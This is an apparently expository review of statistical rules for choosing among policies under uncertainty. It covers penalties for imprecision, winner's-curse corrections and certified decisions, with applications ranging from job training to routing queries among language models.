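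*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) compares minimax regret with significance tests, using data on whether to provide people with information. When the two disagree, the test usually withholds a treatment that the minimax-regret rule provides. But in 18 subgroups the minimax-regret rule withholds a treatment that a one-sided test supports at the 5 or 10 per cent level, often because the two arms have very different sizes. The minimax-regret rule also sometimes provides a treatment whose estimated effect is negative. A planner who has seen the data may find both results hard to accept, so minimax regret is an imperfect standard for judging the penalty.

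The preference for low cutoffs also holds when even unlimited data would not show which policy is better. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (Yata, 2021) finds that the minimax-regret rule is less conservative than tests at the 1 or 5 per cent level.

### Several new policies

Adding new policies makes EWM more likely to replace a good status quo by mistake, because any of their estimates might be too high by chance. *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (2025) computes maximum regret for two new treatments, each tried on 40 people, and a status quo with a known success rate of one half. EWM's maximum regret is about 0.024, compared with about 0.013 for a single new treatment. With two new treatments, regret is highest when both are slightly worse than the status quo.

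The penalty offers much more protection when there are ten new policies. Suppose their estimates are independent and have the same standard error, so that the critical value is 2.568. If all ten are worse than the status quo by 1.15 standard errors, EWM still adopts one of them in 74 per cent of samples, and its regret is 0.85 standard errors. The lower-bound rule almost never adopts any of them. But if one policy is better than the status quo by 2.05 standard errors and the other nine are so bad that neither rule would adopt them, the lower-bound rule's regret is 1.43 standard errors and EWM's is 0.04, so neither rule is better in both cases.

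Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, analyse menus of any size. They consider rules that choose the policy with the highest value of

V̂(π) + a × s(π)

where a can be negative, zero or positive. A negative a gives a risk-aware rule, zero gives EWM, and a positive a gives a rule that favours imprecise policies, which they call optimistic. Optimism makes sense in an experiment that continues, because trying an uncertain option provides information about it, but it looks like a strange choice when the data are fixed.

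Yet in the worst case all three kinds of rule do about equally well. Let n_min be the number of observations on the least-tested policy, and suppose true welfare lies between 0 and 1. Xiao and colleagues prove that every rule has a maximum regret of at least a constant times 1/√n_min. They also prove that if a is anywhere between −c and c, maximum regret is at most

12 × √(log(p/δ) / n_min), where c = √(2 × log(p/δ))

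Here p is the number of policies, and δ is a small number that depends on p and n_min. Apart from the logarithm, this rate is the best possible.

The theorem shows that neither caution nor optimism is disastrous, but it doesn't establish which a planner should choose. In the status quo problem, the 5 per cent test has five times the maximum regret of EWM, but a factor of five doesn't affect a rate. With four policies and 10,000 observations on the least-tested one, the theorem's limit is about 0.23, although no standard error is above 0.01.

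### Which states favour the penalty

Xiao and colleagues distinguish the rules by deriving limits on regret that depend on the state of the world. For any policy π on the menu, let Δ be the amount by which its true welfare falls short of the best, and let s_worse be the largest standard error among the policies truly worse than π. Apart from a small extra term δ, the limits are as follows.

| Rule | Limit on expected regret |
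|---|---|
| EWM | Δ + c × s(π) + c × s_worse |
| Lower bounds (a = −c) | Δ + 2c × s(π) |
| Upper bounds (a = c) | Δ + 2c × s_worse |

Each limit holds for every π, so regret is at most the limit's smallest value over π. The lower-bound rule has low regret if the data cover one good policy well. The upper-bound rule has low regret if the data cover all the bad policies well, because then only a good policy, even one the data cover poorly, can have a high upper bound. EWM's limit is small only when a good policy and every policy worse than it have precise estimates.

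Xiao and colleagues check these conclusions in simulations with 100 policies whose welfare is spread evenly between 0 and 1. In one simulation, the best policy gets 30 per cent of the observations and the others share the rest. With 10,000 observations, the standard error is 0.018 for the best policy and about 0.12 for each of the others. EWM can easily pick one of the many slightly worse policies because its estimate happens to be too high, and the lower-bound rule does best of the three. It also does best when the tenth-best policy gets the 30 per cent. When the best policy, or the ten best, get hardly any observations, the lower-bound rule passes over them and the upper-bound rule does best.

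#### The counting argument

The lower-bound rule needs a precise estimate for only one good policy, while the upper-bound rule needs precise estimates for all the bad ones. Xiao and colleagues therefore argue that the lower-bound rule is better in most states. Suppose m of the p policies, selected at random, have unlimited data and the rest have one observation each. The lower-bound rule then has the smallest regret limit unless the m well-tested policies are the m worst. The chance of this is one in six with four policies and m = 2, and one in 252 with ten policies and m = 5.

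Because this argument compares only upper limits, Xiao and colleagues also count how often each rule has the lowest regret in simulations. With two policies, the lower-bound and upper-bound rules are each best in half the cases. As the number of policies grows, the share of cases in which the lower-bound rule is best quickly approaches one.

A simple calculation shows why menu size matters so much. Suppose the true welfare of each policy is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Half the policies have estimates with no error, and the other half have independent estimates with a standard error of 3. The table gives average regret.

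| | Two policies | 100 policies |
|---|---|---|
| EWM | 0.32 | about 1.8 |
| Lower-bound rule | 0.48 | about 0.26 |
| Bayesian shrinkage with the right prior | 0.15 | about 0.26 |

With 100 policies, EWM nearly always picks one of the 50 imprecise policies, because the highest of their noisy estimates is around 7. The policy it picks is worth only about 0.7 on average. The lower-bound rule in practice picks the best of the 50 policies with exact estimates, which is worth about 2.25. The best of all 100 is worth about 2.5, so average regret is about 1.8 under EWM and about 0.25 under the lower-bound rule. With two policies, the lower-bound rule almost always picks the one with the exact estimate, even when that policy is poor.

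Shrinkage does well in both cases. On the large menu, it lowers the leading candidates' estimates, as the penalty does, because they are all far above the prior mean. On the menu of two, the imprecise policy's estimate is below the prior mean half the time, and shrinkage then raises that estimate.

Both the counting argument and this calculation assume that the precision of a policy's estimate is unrelated to the policy's quality. The penalty does better than they imply if good policies tend to have the most data, and worse if they tend to have the least. The counting argument also weights every state equally, so a rule could win narrowly in most states but lose by a lot in the others.

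#### No rule is best in every state

Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule can do nearly as well in every state as the best rule for that state. They compare each rule only with rules whose maximum regret is close to the lowest possible, because otherwise a rule that always picked A would be unbeatable whenever A was best. For any rule the planner uses, there is a state in which its regret is many times that of one of these comparison rules, and the ratio grows without limit as the data increase.

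The proof uses two policies and two mirror-image states. The first policy is better in one state, and the second is better by the same amount in the other. A rule that favours the first policy does better in the first state and worse in the second. EWM balances the two states, so any rule has at least as much regret as EWM in at least one of them. A rule that favours the better policy has far less regret than EWM.

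The ratio can be enormous even when both regrets are negligible. With 100 observations on each policy, the policies' welfare differs by 1 in the states used in the proof, which is about seven standard errors. EWM's regret is then less than one trillionth, so a planner has no reason to care that another rule's regret is even smaller.

The problem does arise for smaller differences, though. In the status quo example, if the new policy is better by 1.45 standard errors, the 5 per cent test has a regret of 0.84 and EWM has 0.11. If it is worse by the same amount, the test has a regret of 0.001 and EWM again has 0.11. Each rule has many times the regret of the other in one of the two states, so a planner can't choose between them without giving some states more weight.

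### A criterion that favours the penalty

Xiao and colleagues propose one such weighting. They divide the regret in each state by the difficulty of estimating the best policy's welfare. They define this difficulty as the smallest average error that a good estimator could achieve if the best policy were known. They then look for the rule that minimizes the largest value of this ratio across states. Under the lower-bound rule, the ratio stays below a constant times √(log n), where n is the total number of observations, provided the rule's confidence level rises with n. Under EWM and the upper-bound rule, the ratio can be arbitrarily large.

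Their example for EWM has two policies. The better one yields 0.1 more welfare and has a growing number of observations, while the other has only one. EWM picks the worse policy in about 46 per cent of samples, so its regret stays near 0.046 while the better policy's standard error shrinks. The ratio of regret to that standard error is about 4.6 when the better policy has 10,000 observations and about 46 when it has a million.

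This may only restate what the penalty does, rather than give a reason to use it. Xiao and colleagues prove that their measure of difficulty is always proportional to the standard error of the best policy, s(b). A rule therefore does well by their criterion when its regret is small relative to s(b). The lower-bound rule does well because its regret bound is a multiple of s(b), which was already known.

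Anyone defending this weighting would have to explain why regret matters less when the best policy is hard to estimate. On the example menu, it treats a regret of 3 when A is best as no worse than a regret of 0.4 when C is best. The people who lose 3 units of welfare have no reason to agree. An official might be blamed more for missing a well-documented policy than an obscure one, but that concerns the official's reputation, not welfare.

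The criterion also has the strange consequence that better information about the status quo makes it harder to replace, even if nothing about the new policy has changed. If the planner knows the status quo's welfare exactly, s(b) is zero whenever the status quo is best, and any regret in that state makes the ratio infinite. The planner can avoid this only by never adopting anything new. With finite data the effect is milder. For example, with a million observations, nearly all of them on the status quo, Xiao and colleagues' choice of confidence level gives a penalty of about 3.9 standard errors, so a new policy needs a far larger estimated gain than under a 5 per cent test.

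Xiao and colleagues call the result a characterisation of pessimism, which is fair. It shows that the penalty works well when the data cover the best policy but, like the earlier regret bounds, not that such coverage is likely.

### Simulations based on real trials

Chernozhukov and colleagues compare the rules in simulations based on their three trials, in Haryana, Kenya and India. They treat each policy's estimated welfare as its true welfare, then add independent normal errors whose standard deviations equal the estimated standard errors. They repeat this 10,000 times, using a 95 per cent confidence level for the lower-bound rule, and measure regret as a percentage of the best policy's welfare.

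| Outcome | Rule | Mean regret | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measles shots | EWM | 7.98 | 2.12 | 32.10 |
| | Lower-bound | 8.89 | 10.02 | 12.84 |
| Shots per dollar | EWM | 1.74 | 1.77 | 4.89 |
| | Lower-bound | 1.02 | 0.00 | 3.83 |
| Health savings | EWM | 15.90 | 17.21 | 33.85 |
| | Lower-bound | 28.13 | 30.77 | 41.45 |
| Sobriety incentives | EWM | 1.38 | 1.08 | 4.46 |
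| | Lower-bound | 0.84 | 0.47 | 2.21 |

For measles shots, EWM usually chooses a policy close to the best, but in one sample out of 20 it loses at least 32 per cent of the achievable welfare, nearly as much as the 34 per cent lost by ignoring the data and keeping the control policy. The lower-bound rule typically loses about 10 per cent and rarely much more. A planner who cares about average welfare should prefer EWM here by a small margin. One who averages squared regret, or who fears a very bad choice, might well prefer the lower-bound rule. The lower-bound rule also gives a higher guarantee, on average 22 per cent below the best policy's welfare, compared with 36 per cent below for EWM's choice.

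For health savings, the lower-bound rule is worse on all three measures of regret. Chernozhukov and colleagues explain that the best policy in this simulation is also the least precisely estimated, so the rule penalises it more than any other. The guarantee is again higher, at 45 per cent below the best instead of 54, but mean regret is 12 percentage points higher.

The lower-bound rule is better on all three measures for shots per dollar and for sobriety incentives, where the best policies have fairly precise estimates. In the sobriety trial, the difference in mean regret is small, at less than a tenth of a day's work over the 15 days of incentives. Using that trial's data without a penalty barely reduces mean regret, from 1.43 per cent when every driver gets the control treatment to 1.38 per cent under EWM.

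One reason the simulations are an uncertain guide to real decisions is that they treat the estimates as the truth, which makes EWM's original choice the best policy by construction. In the Kenyan trial, that policy had an estimate of 890 shillings and the largest standard error of any candidate, so luck probably accounts for part of its lead. If its true welfare were closer to that of the well-estimated policies, the lower-bound rule would lose less by avoiding it. The simulation therefore probably overstates the welfare lost to the penalty in this case.

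The other is the assumption of independent errors. This is fairly reasonable for the 75 immunisation policies, which are mostly separate arms of one trial, but unrealistic for the 625 Kenyan assignment rules. Two rules that differ only for married women share the rest of their data, so their errors should be similar. Making all 625 errors independent gives EWM many more chances to pick a policy by luck than it would have in practice. It also raises the lower-bound rule's critical value to about 3.8, which makes the rule more cautious than it would be with correlated errors. These effects increase the regret of both rules, and the published results do not show which rule's regret increases more.

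## Other ways to attach a guarantee to a chosen policy

In the simulations based on the Kenyan savings trial, EWM had lower regret than the lower-bound rule but came with a lower guarantee. A planner who prefers EWM for its regret may still have to tell the treasury what to expect. The planner can pick the policy with the highest estimate, then compute a lower bound for that policy that accounts for how it was picked.

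### Bounding the winner's welfare

The simplest method is to report the winner's simultaneous lower bound, which is 3.30 for A on the example menu. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2018) calls this projection. Projection deducts 6.7 from A's estimate whether A wins narrowly or by a wide margin.

Their conditional method uses only samples in which A wins. Since B's estimate is 9.0, A's estimate in those samples must be higher, so it follows a normal distribution with everything below 9.0 cut off. The lower bound for A is −17.1, the true welfare at which A's estimate would reach 10.0 in just 5 per cent of those samples.

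This absurd figure comes from the narrow win. If A were really worth −17, its estimate would almost never reach 9.0, but when it did, it would usually land just above 9.0, and 10.0 is not far above. *Post-Selection Inference for Partially Identified Parameters* (2024) gives an approximation for a winner with standard error s that beats the cutoff a by δ:

lower bound ≈ a + s² × log(0.05) / δ + δ/2

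The logarithm is about −3, so the bound falls without limit as the lead δ shrinks. If the lead were 0.5 instead of 1, A's bound would be about −45. Kivaranovic and Leeb proved that the conditional intervals have infinite expected length.

Andrews and colleagues therefore propose a hybrid. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) derives the one-sided version. The analyst first computes simultaneous lower bounds at 99.5 per cent confidence, which uses a tenth of the allowed 5 per cent error rate. The bound for A is 0.93. The analyst then repeats the conditional calculation on the assumption that the simultaneous bounds hold, so the result for A cannot fall below 0.93. The table shows A's 95 per cent lower bound under each method if A's estimate were 10, 15 or 20 and the other three estimates stayed the same.

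| A's estimate | No correction | Projection | Conditional | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.1 | 3.3 | −17.1 | 1.0 |
| 15 | 10.1 | 8.3 | 9.2 | 9.1 |
| 20 | 15.1 | 13.3 | 15.0 | 14.9 |

Projection gives the best valid bound when the top policies are close, and the conditional method does when one policy is clearly ahead. The hybrid is much better than the conditional method in the first case and a little worse in the second. Andrews and colleagues recommend the hybrid as the default.

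The conditional method does offer a stronger guarantee. When all four policies are equally good, the lower-bound rule seldom picks A, but when it does, its reported number is too high about half the time. A conditional bound for A is too high in only 5 per cent of the samples in which A wins. That would matter to the people who run A, who hear about the analysis only if A comes first. Projection and the hybrid guarantee 95 per cent coverage only on average over all possible winners. But *Locally Simultaneous Inference* cites a proof by Goeman and Solari that every conditional method has less statistical power than some simultaneous method.

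Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, adapt a simultaneous method to the number of policies that come close to the winner. They start from a hypothetical list of true welfares and put an interval around each. The half-width is the larger of a number r and half the gap between that policy's welfare and the highest in the list. They choose r so that all the estimates fall inside their intervals at once with 95 per cent probability. A policy far below the best has such a wide interval that its estimate almost never falls outside, so it adds little to the 5 per cent chance of a miss. The "zoom" interval for the winner then contains every value its welfare takes in the lists whose intervals contain all the observed estimates.

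When the winner's lead is large enough, the zoom interval approaches the uncorrected one. The hybrid interval stays slightly wider, because its first step uses part of the allowed error probability. Zoom also works when the analyst doesn't know the correlations between the errors. But the lead has to be very large to narrow the interval. Suppose ten policies have standard errors of 1 and nine of them tie for second place. In the simplest version, the lower end of the 95 per cent interval is 2.81 below the winner's estimate, the same as under a Bonferroni correction, until the lead exceeds 11.2 standard errors. At a lead of 12 it is 2.03 below, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary two-sided interval.

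### A job-training site that did not replicate

JOBSTART, an American experiment of the 1980s, offered training to high-school dropouts at 13 sites. Only the San Jose site had a large effect, an estimated gain of more than $6,500 in earnings per person over two years. The US Department of Labor then tried the San Jose model at 12 other sites, where the estimated effect was −$1,135, with a standard error of $1,315. San Jose had attracted attention partly because its estimate was the highest of 13, so the optimizer's curse is an obvious possible explanation for the difference.

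Andrews and colleagues first simulated trials like JOBSTART. The winner's estimate was too high nearly 90 per cent of the time, and the ordinary 95 per cent interval contained the truth in less than 82 per cent of samples. In the actual data, though, San Jose led so clearly that the conditional and hybrid corrections changed its estimate by at most $3 and the length of its interval by about 4 per cent. The projection interval was over 47 per cent longer than the ordinary one. Even with the corrections, the San Jose result implied positive estimates at the new sites, so the curse alone cannot explain the failure. (The original report gave only significance levels, so Andrews and colleagues had to infer the standard errors.)

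In their second application, the leading estimates are much closer together. They select neighbourhoods with high estimated upward mobility in the 50 largest commuting zones in the United States and ask how much higher in the national income distribution children from poorer families end up if they grow up there.

| Method | Average estimated gain, percentile points | Average width of 95% interval |
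|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.25 | 1.13 |
| Hybrid | 10.27 | 3.58 |
| Conditional | 8.19 | 21.46 |

They also tested empirical Bayes intervals based on a normal prior. These contained the true value in between 1 per cent and just over 80 per cent of simulations, depending on the commuting zone. An estimated prior with the wrong shape is therefore a poor basis for a guarantee, though shrinkage may still be a good way to choose a policy.

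A planner could avoid all these corrections by using half the data to choose and the other half to estimate. In the JOBSTART simulations, the site chosen this way was worth $514 less on average than the site chosen with all the data, a loss of over a quarter of the programme's effect.

### The chosen policy and the best available one

A lower bound on the welfare of the best policy on the menu is a weaker claim than one on the welfare of the chosen policy. Suppose a planner picks B before seeing the data, and B's ordinary 95 per cent lower bound is 7.4. The best policy is at least as good as B, so the planner can report 7.4 as a 95 per cent lower bound on the best policy's welfare. If the planner then follows EWM and implements A, that bound does not apply to A. A lower bound on the chosen policy's welfare is always a lower bound on the best policy's welfare too, so the number reported by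 the lower-bound rule is valid for both. Zrnic and Fithian prove that their basic zoom interval also covers the welfare of both policies.

The weaker claim is useful to someone who has not yet decided to act. *On the Lower Confidence Band for the Optimal Welfare in Policy Learning* (Ponomarev and Semenova, 2024) gives the example of a firm deciding whether to build a training centre, which first wants to know whether any way of selecting trainees would be worth the cost.

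Subtracting 1.645 standard errors from a policy's estimated welfare gives a lower confidence bound. Ponomarev and Semenova show that a slightly worse policy can give a higher bound than the best policy if its welfare is easier to estimate. In their example, treatment raises the average outcome of one group by ε and lowers that of another by ε. Outcomes have a variance of 1 with treatment and 10 without. The best policy treats only the group that benefits, so estimating its welfare requires the noisier outcomes of untreated people, while estimating the welfare of treating everyone requires only the outcomes of treated people.

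Suppose the two kinds of people are equally common and a trial of 10,000 people treats half of each. The standard error is about 0.033 for the best policy and 0.014 for treating everyone. The smaller standard error raises the bound by 0.031 on average, while treating everyone loses ε/2 in welfare. Treating everyone therefore gives the higher average bound whenever ε is below about 0.06, even though it is the worse policy. In that case, the firm should report the bound from treating everyone but implement the best policy.

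They prove that this effect is as large as ordinary sampling error only when the margin condition can fail, that is, when too many people may have treatment effects close to zero. When the margin condition holds, EWM's regret can shrink faster than 1/√n.

Their real example is an experiment under the Job Training Partnership Act with 9,223 applicants. The outcome is the gain in earnings per applicant over 30 months, in dollars, compared with training nobody.

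| Who gets training | Estimated gain (standard error) | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,289.66 (347.82) | 717.52 |
| Selected by past earnings, using a regression | 1,043.22 (394.67) | 394.03 |
| Selected by past earnings, using a random forest | 1,069.50 (335.24) | 518.06 |
| Selected by past earnings and education, using a random forest | 996.43 (393.99) | 348.31 |

In theory, the best targeted policy cannot be worse than treating everyone, but in these data the targeted policies have lower estimates and much lower bounds. This is probably because the treatment effects vary little with past earnings or because the methods estimate them badly.

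Ponomarev and Semenova then try three simple policies that train everyone with at most 11, 15 or 18 years of education, the last of which includes the whole sample. The cutoff of 15 years has the highest estimate, at 1,440.25. The highest simultaneous lower bound among the three is 783.28, more than treating everyone gives. With all twelve cutoffs from 7 to 18, the larger critical value lowers the bound to 649.53, and screening out the poor cutoffs raises it to 724.26.

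Ponomarev and Semenova warn that their bounds generally do not hold for a chosen policy. The bound of 783.28 does hold if the planner implements the policy with the highest bound, because that is the lower-bound rule. The bound of 724.26 might not hold, because a guarantee for the chosen policy needs a stricter screen.

### Certified decisions

All the bounds on a chosen policy's welfare are examples of the certified decisions that Andrews and Chen study. Formally, let Y be the data, θ the true state of the world and L(a, θ) the loss from action a in that state. The recommended action δ(Y) and the reported number R(Y) must satisfy, in every state under consideration,

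Pr[L(δ(Y), θ) ≤ R(Y)] ≥ 1 − α

If the loss is welfare with a minus sign, this is the reporting guarantee.

Any confidence set provides a certificate for whatever action the analyst recommends. Suppose the set contains the true state with probability at least 1 − α, and let R be the action's largest loss over the set. The actual loss is at most R whenever the true state is in the set, so this bound holds with probability at least 1 − α. The analyst gets the lowest R by choosing the action whose largest loss over the set is smallest.

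Their main theorem is the converse: a worst-case choice over some confidence set matches or beats every certified decision. The proof takes only a few lines. Start with any certified decision, and collect all the states in which the recommended action's loss is at most the reported number. The certificate says that the true state is among them with probability at least 1 − α, so they form a confidence set. The original action's largest loss over this set is at most the reported number. The action that does best in the worst case therefore has a certificate at least as good. (If no action attains the minimum exactly, the result holds up to an arbitrarily small amount.)

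The theorem allows any confidence set, so it covers even EWM. The lower bounds can be formed by subtracting the same amount c from every estimate, instead of a multiple of each policy's standard error. The amount c is set so that the largest unstandardised error, s(π) × Z(π), stays below it in 95 per cent of samples. Equal deductions leave the ranking unchanged, so the worst-case choice is the policy with the highest estimate, which is the one EWM chooses.

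On the example menu, the common deduction c is 4.93, almost entirely because of A's large standard error. EWM with this deduction certifies A at 5.07, which is higher than A's projection bound of 3.30 but lower than the 6.77 that the lower-bound rule certifies for B. No rule improves in every sample on EWM with the common deduction. If A's estimate were 15, for example, EWM would certify A at 10.07 and the lower-bound rule would certify it at only 8.30. But choosing by EWM and then reporting the projection bound never gives a higher guarantee than the lower-bound rule, which reports the highest of the same bounds, so a planner who cares only about the guarantee has no reason to do it.

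The choice of loss matters even more. Andrews and Chen consider a single new treatment with a normally distributed estimated gain. If the certificate is about welfare, the best certified decision is to adopt the treatment only when it passes a one-sided significance test. If the certificate is about regret, minimizing worst-case regret over the usual two-sided confidence interval means adopting the treatment whenever its estimated gain is positive, at any confidence level. In the example of A and B, the second approach leads to choosing A, with a certificate that its regret relative to B is at most 1.96 × 3.16 − 1, or 5.2. The limit for B would be 7.2. So wanting a guarantee does not by itself justify a penalty for imprecision, which comes from wanting a guaranteed level of welfare.

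Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues proved a parallel result earlier for conformal prediction, according to Andrews and Chen. Conformal methods produce a set of outcomes that contains the true outcome of one new case, such as a patient's diagnosis, with a stated probability. Choosing an action and a loss bound to minimize the average bound is equivalent to choosing a prediction set to minimize the average worst-case loss. In conformal prediction the outcome is itself random, whereas in policy choice the true welfare is fixed and only the data vary.

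### Adopting a certified recommendation

An official who cannot check the analysis risks little by adopting a recommendation only when its bound is at least as good as a safe option, as the earlier example with a safe option worth 0.6 showed. The general limit follows in the same way. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, the safe option has a known loss of C, and the official adopts only if the certified loss R is at most C. The official then loses more than C only if the certificate fails, which has a probability of at most α, and the extra loss is at most 1 − C. Expected loss is therefore at most

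C + α(1 − C)

In the earlier example, C is 0.4 and α is 5 per cent, so the limit is 0.43. An official who wants a limit of 0.41 can either raise the confidence level to 98.3 per cent or adopt each eligible recommendation with probability one third.

An official who looked only at the worst case would never adopt anything, because the safe option's loss of 0.4 is below 0.43. To adopt, the official needs some optimism from outside the data. Andrews and Chen therefore study someone who weighs the worst case against a personal expectation that recommendations usually do better than their certificates. Among rules that depend only on the certificate, the best for this person is either never to adopt, or to adopt whenever R is at most C and, when R is a little higher, to adopt with a probability that falls as R rises.

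### Where families move

Their first application is Creating Moves to Opportunity, an experiment that helped low-income families in Seattle move to neighbourhoods with high estimated upward mobility. Researchers had drawn opposite conclusions from the same estimates. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey found that the recommended neighbourhoods were better on average than the ones where families with housing vouchers lived. Mogstad and colleagues found that none of the 397 neighbourhoods in Seattle and King County could be confidently placed in the top third or excluded from the bottom third.

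Andrews and Chen show that the two analyses make different assumptions about where families go. One assumes that families spread evenly over all the recommended neighbourhoods, so only the average matters, while the other allows that they might all end up in the worst one, so every recommended neighbourhood has to be good. Let ρ be the smallest share of the recommended neighbourhoods that the families spread over. For each ρ, they certify the gain under the least favourable pattern of moves that ρ allows.

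In King County, if families start where voucher holders live and spread evenly across the recommended neighbourhoods (ρ = 1), the certified gain is 4.0 percentile points of adult income rank. The gain is positive when ρ is at least 0.45. In the experiment, families moved to 46 of 132 recommended neighbourhoods, which suggests a ρ of at most 0.35, and at 0.35 the certified gain is slightly negative. If families might also come from the best of the neighbourhoods that were not recommended, ρ must be at least 0.8 for the gain to be positive. Most of the 50 largest commuting zones need less spreading than King County.

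These certificates subtract the same amount whichever neighbourhoods the analyst recommends, so the recommendations follow EWM. Andrews and Chen also try a version that penalises imprecise neighbourhoods, but this does not always raise the guarantee. With voucher holders' actual starting points and ρ = 0.5, the median certificate across the 50 zones is 4.0 with the penalty and 4.5 without it. The penalty may look worse than it should because they add up the neighbourhoods' standard errors to make the calculation manageable, which overstates the uncertainty of an average.

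### Routing queries to language models

The second application is sending queries to the best language model when its quality is uncertain. The data are scores as of August 24, 2026 from Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. The scores use the Elo scale from chess, on which a lead of 4 points means winning about 50.6 per cent of comparisons. Andrews and Chen treat the errors in the scores as independent.

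Every method selects Claude Fable from all 394 models and Kimi K3 from the 218 non-proprietary models. The certificates differ by at most 4 points, so the choice of method hardly matters. The conditional and hybrid bounds are the highest on the full list, which has a clear winner. They do less well on the non-proprietary list, where GLM 5.3 is close behind Kimi K3. Splitting queries among models lowers the certificate on the full list by about 10 points, because the critical value for splits grows with the square root of the number of models.

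Andrews and Chen then subtract each model's price, using market shares to estimate that customers would pay $9.24 per million tokens for 100 extra points. On the non-proprietary list, GLM 5.3 now has the highest estimate but a much larger standard error than the runner-up, Mimo 2.5. The lower-bound rule picks Mimo 2.5 and certifies a higher value than any method that must certify GLM 5.3. This advantage is sensitive to how much customers value quality relative to price. If they valued it twice as much, every method would pick GLM 5.3, and if they valued it half as much, every method would pick Mimo 2.5.

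### Certificates from e-values

The limit of C + α(1 − C) requires a cap on losses, because the loss could otherwise be arbitrarily large when a certificate fails. Certificates based on e-values need no cap. An e-value against a state θ is the payoff of a $1 bet that θ is false, at odds that give the bettor no profit on average if θ is true. A large payoff is therefore evidence against θ. An e-certificate is a reported number R such that the loss L divided by R averages at most 1 in every state. To construct one, the analyst takes each action, divides its loss in each state by the e-value against that state, so that implausible states count for less, and picks the action whose largest result is smallest.

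If the official adopts the policy only when R is at most C, the loss is never more than C times the larger of L/R and 1. That larger number is at most 2 on average, so the expected loss is at most 2C. When C is 0.4, this bound is 0.8, compared with 0.43 for an ordinary certificate, so an official whose losses are capped would usually prefer the ordinary certificate.

E-certificates can look misleadingly good because they limit only an average. For Claude Fable, the certified regret on the Arena scale is 7.29 with e-values and 20.45 with an ordinary 95 per cent certificate. By Markov's inequality, the e-value figure implies with 95 per cent confidence only that regret is below 7.29/0.05, or about 146.

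### When welfare is known only up to a range

Sometimes even unlimited data would not determine a policy's welfare exactly. Suppose outcomes lie between 0 and 10, and a tenth of the population belongs to a group that has never received the treatment. That group could add anything from 0 to 1 to the average. If everyone else contributes an estimated 6.0, with a standard error of 0.2, the policy's welfare is between about 6 and 7, and the 95 per cent lower bound for this policy alone is 6.0 − 1.645 × 0.2, or 5.67. A larger study would reduce the 0.33 deducted for sampling error, but the untreated group's contribution could still be anything from 0 to 1.

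Andrews and Chen's results still hold without modification, because their proofs require only that the confidence set contain the true state. *Post-Selection Inference for Partially Identified Parameters* extends the projection and hybrid intervals to policies selected in this situation.

Chernozhukov and colleagues describe a certified rule by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) for recommendations about releasing defendants before trial. The existing recommendations follow mechanically from risk scores, so no two defendants in the data have the same score but different recommendations. The rule changes the existing policy only where the data and assumptions show that the change would not make things worse.

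For example, suppose the existing policy recommends release at a score of 3 and detention at 4. Released defendants with a score of 3 have an average outcome of 0.80, and the analyst assumes that one more point of risk lowers this by at most 0.10. Release at a score of 4 is then worth at least 0.70. If detention at that score has an average outcome of 0.66, release looks better. But with a margin of error of 0.03 on each average, release might be worth only 0.67 and detention as much as 0.69, so the rule keeps detention. Ben-Michael and colleagues use two-sided confidence bands because the comparison requires a low value for the new policy and a high value for the old one.

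If the bands contain the true values and the assumption is right, the new policy is at least as good as the old one. A larger sample would shrink the margins and allow a switch from detention to release. But if detention were worth 0.75 and release 0.80, no amount of data from the existing policy would allow the switch, because the assumption guarantees only that release is worth at least 0.70.
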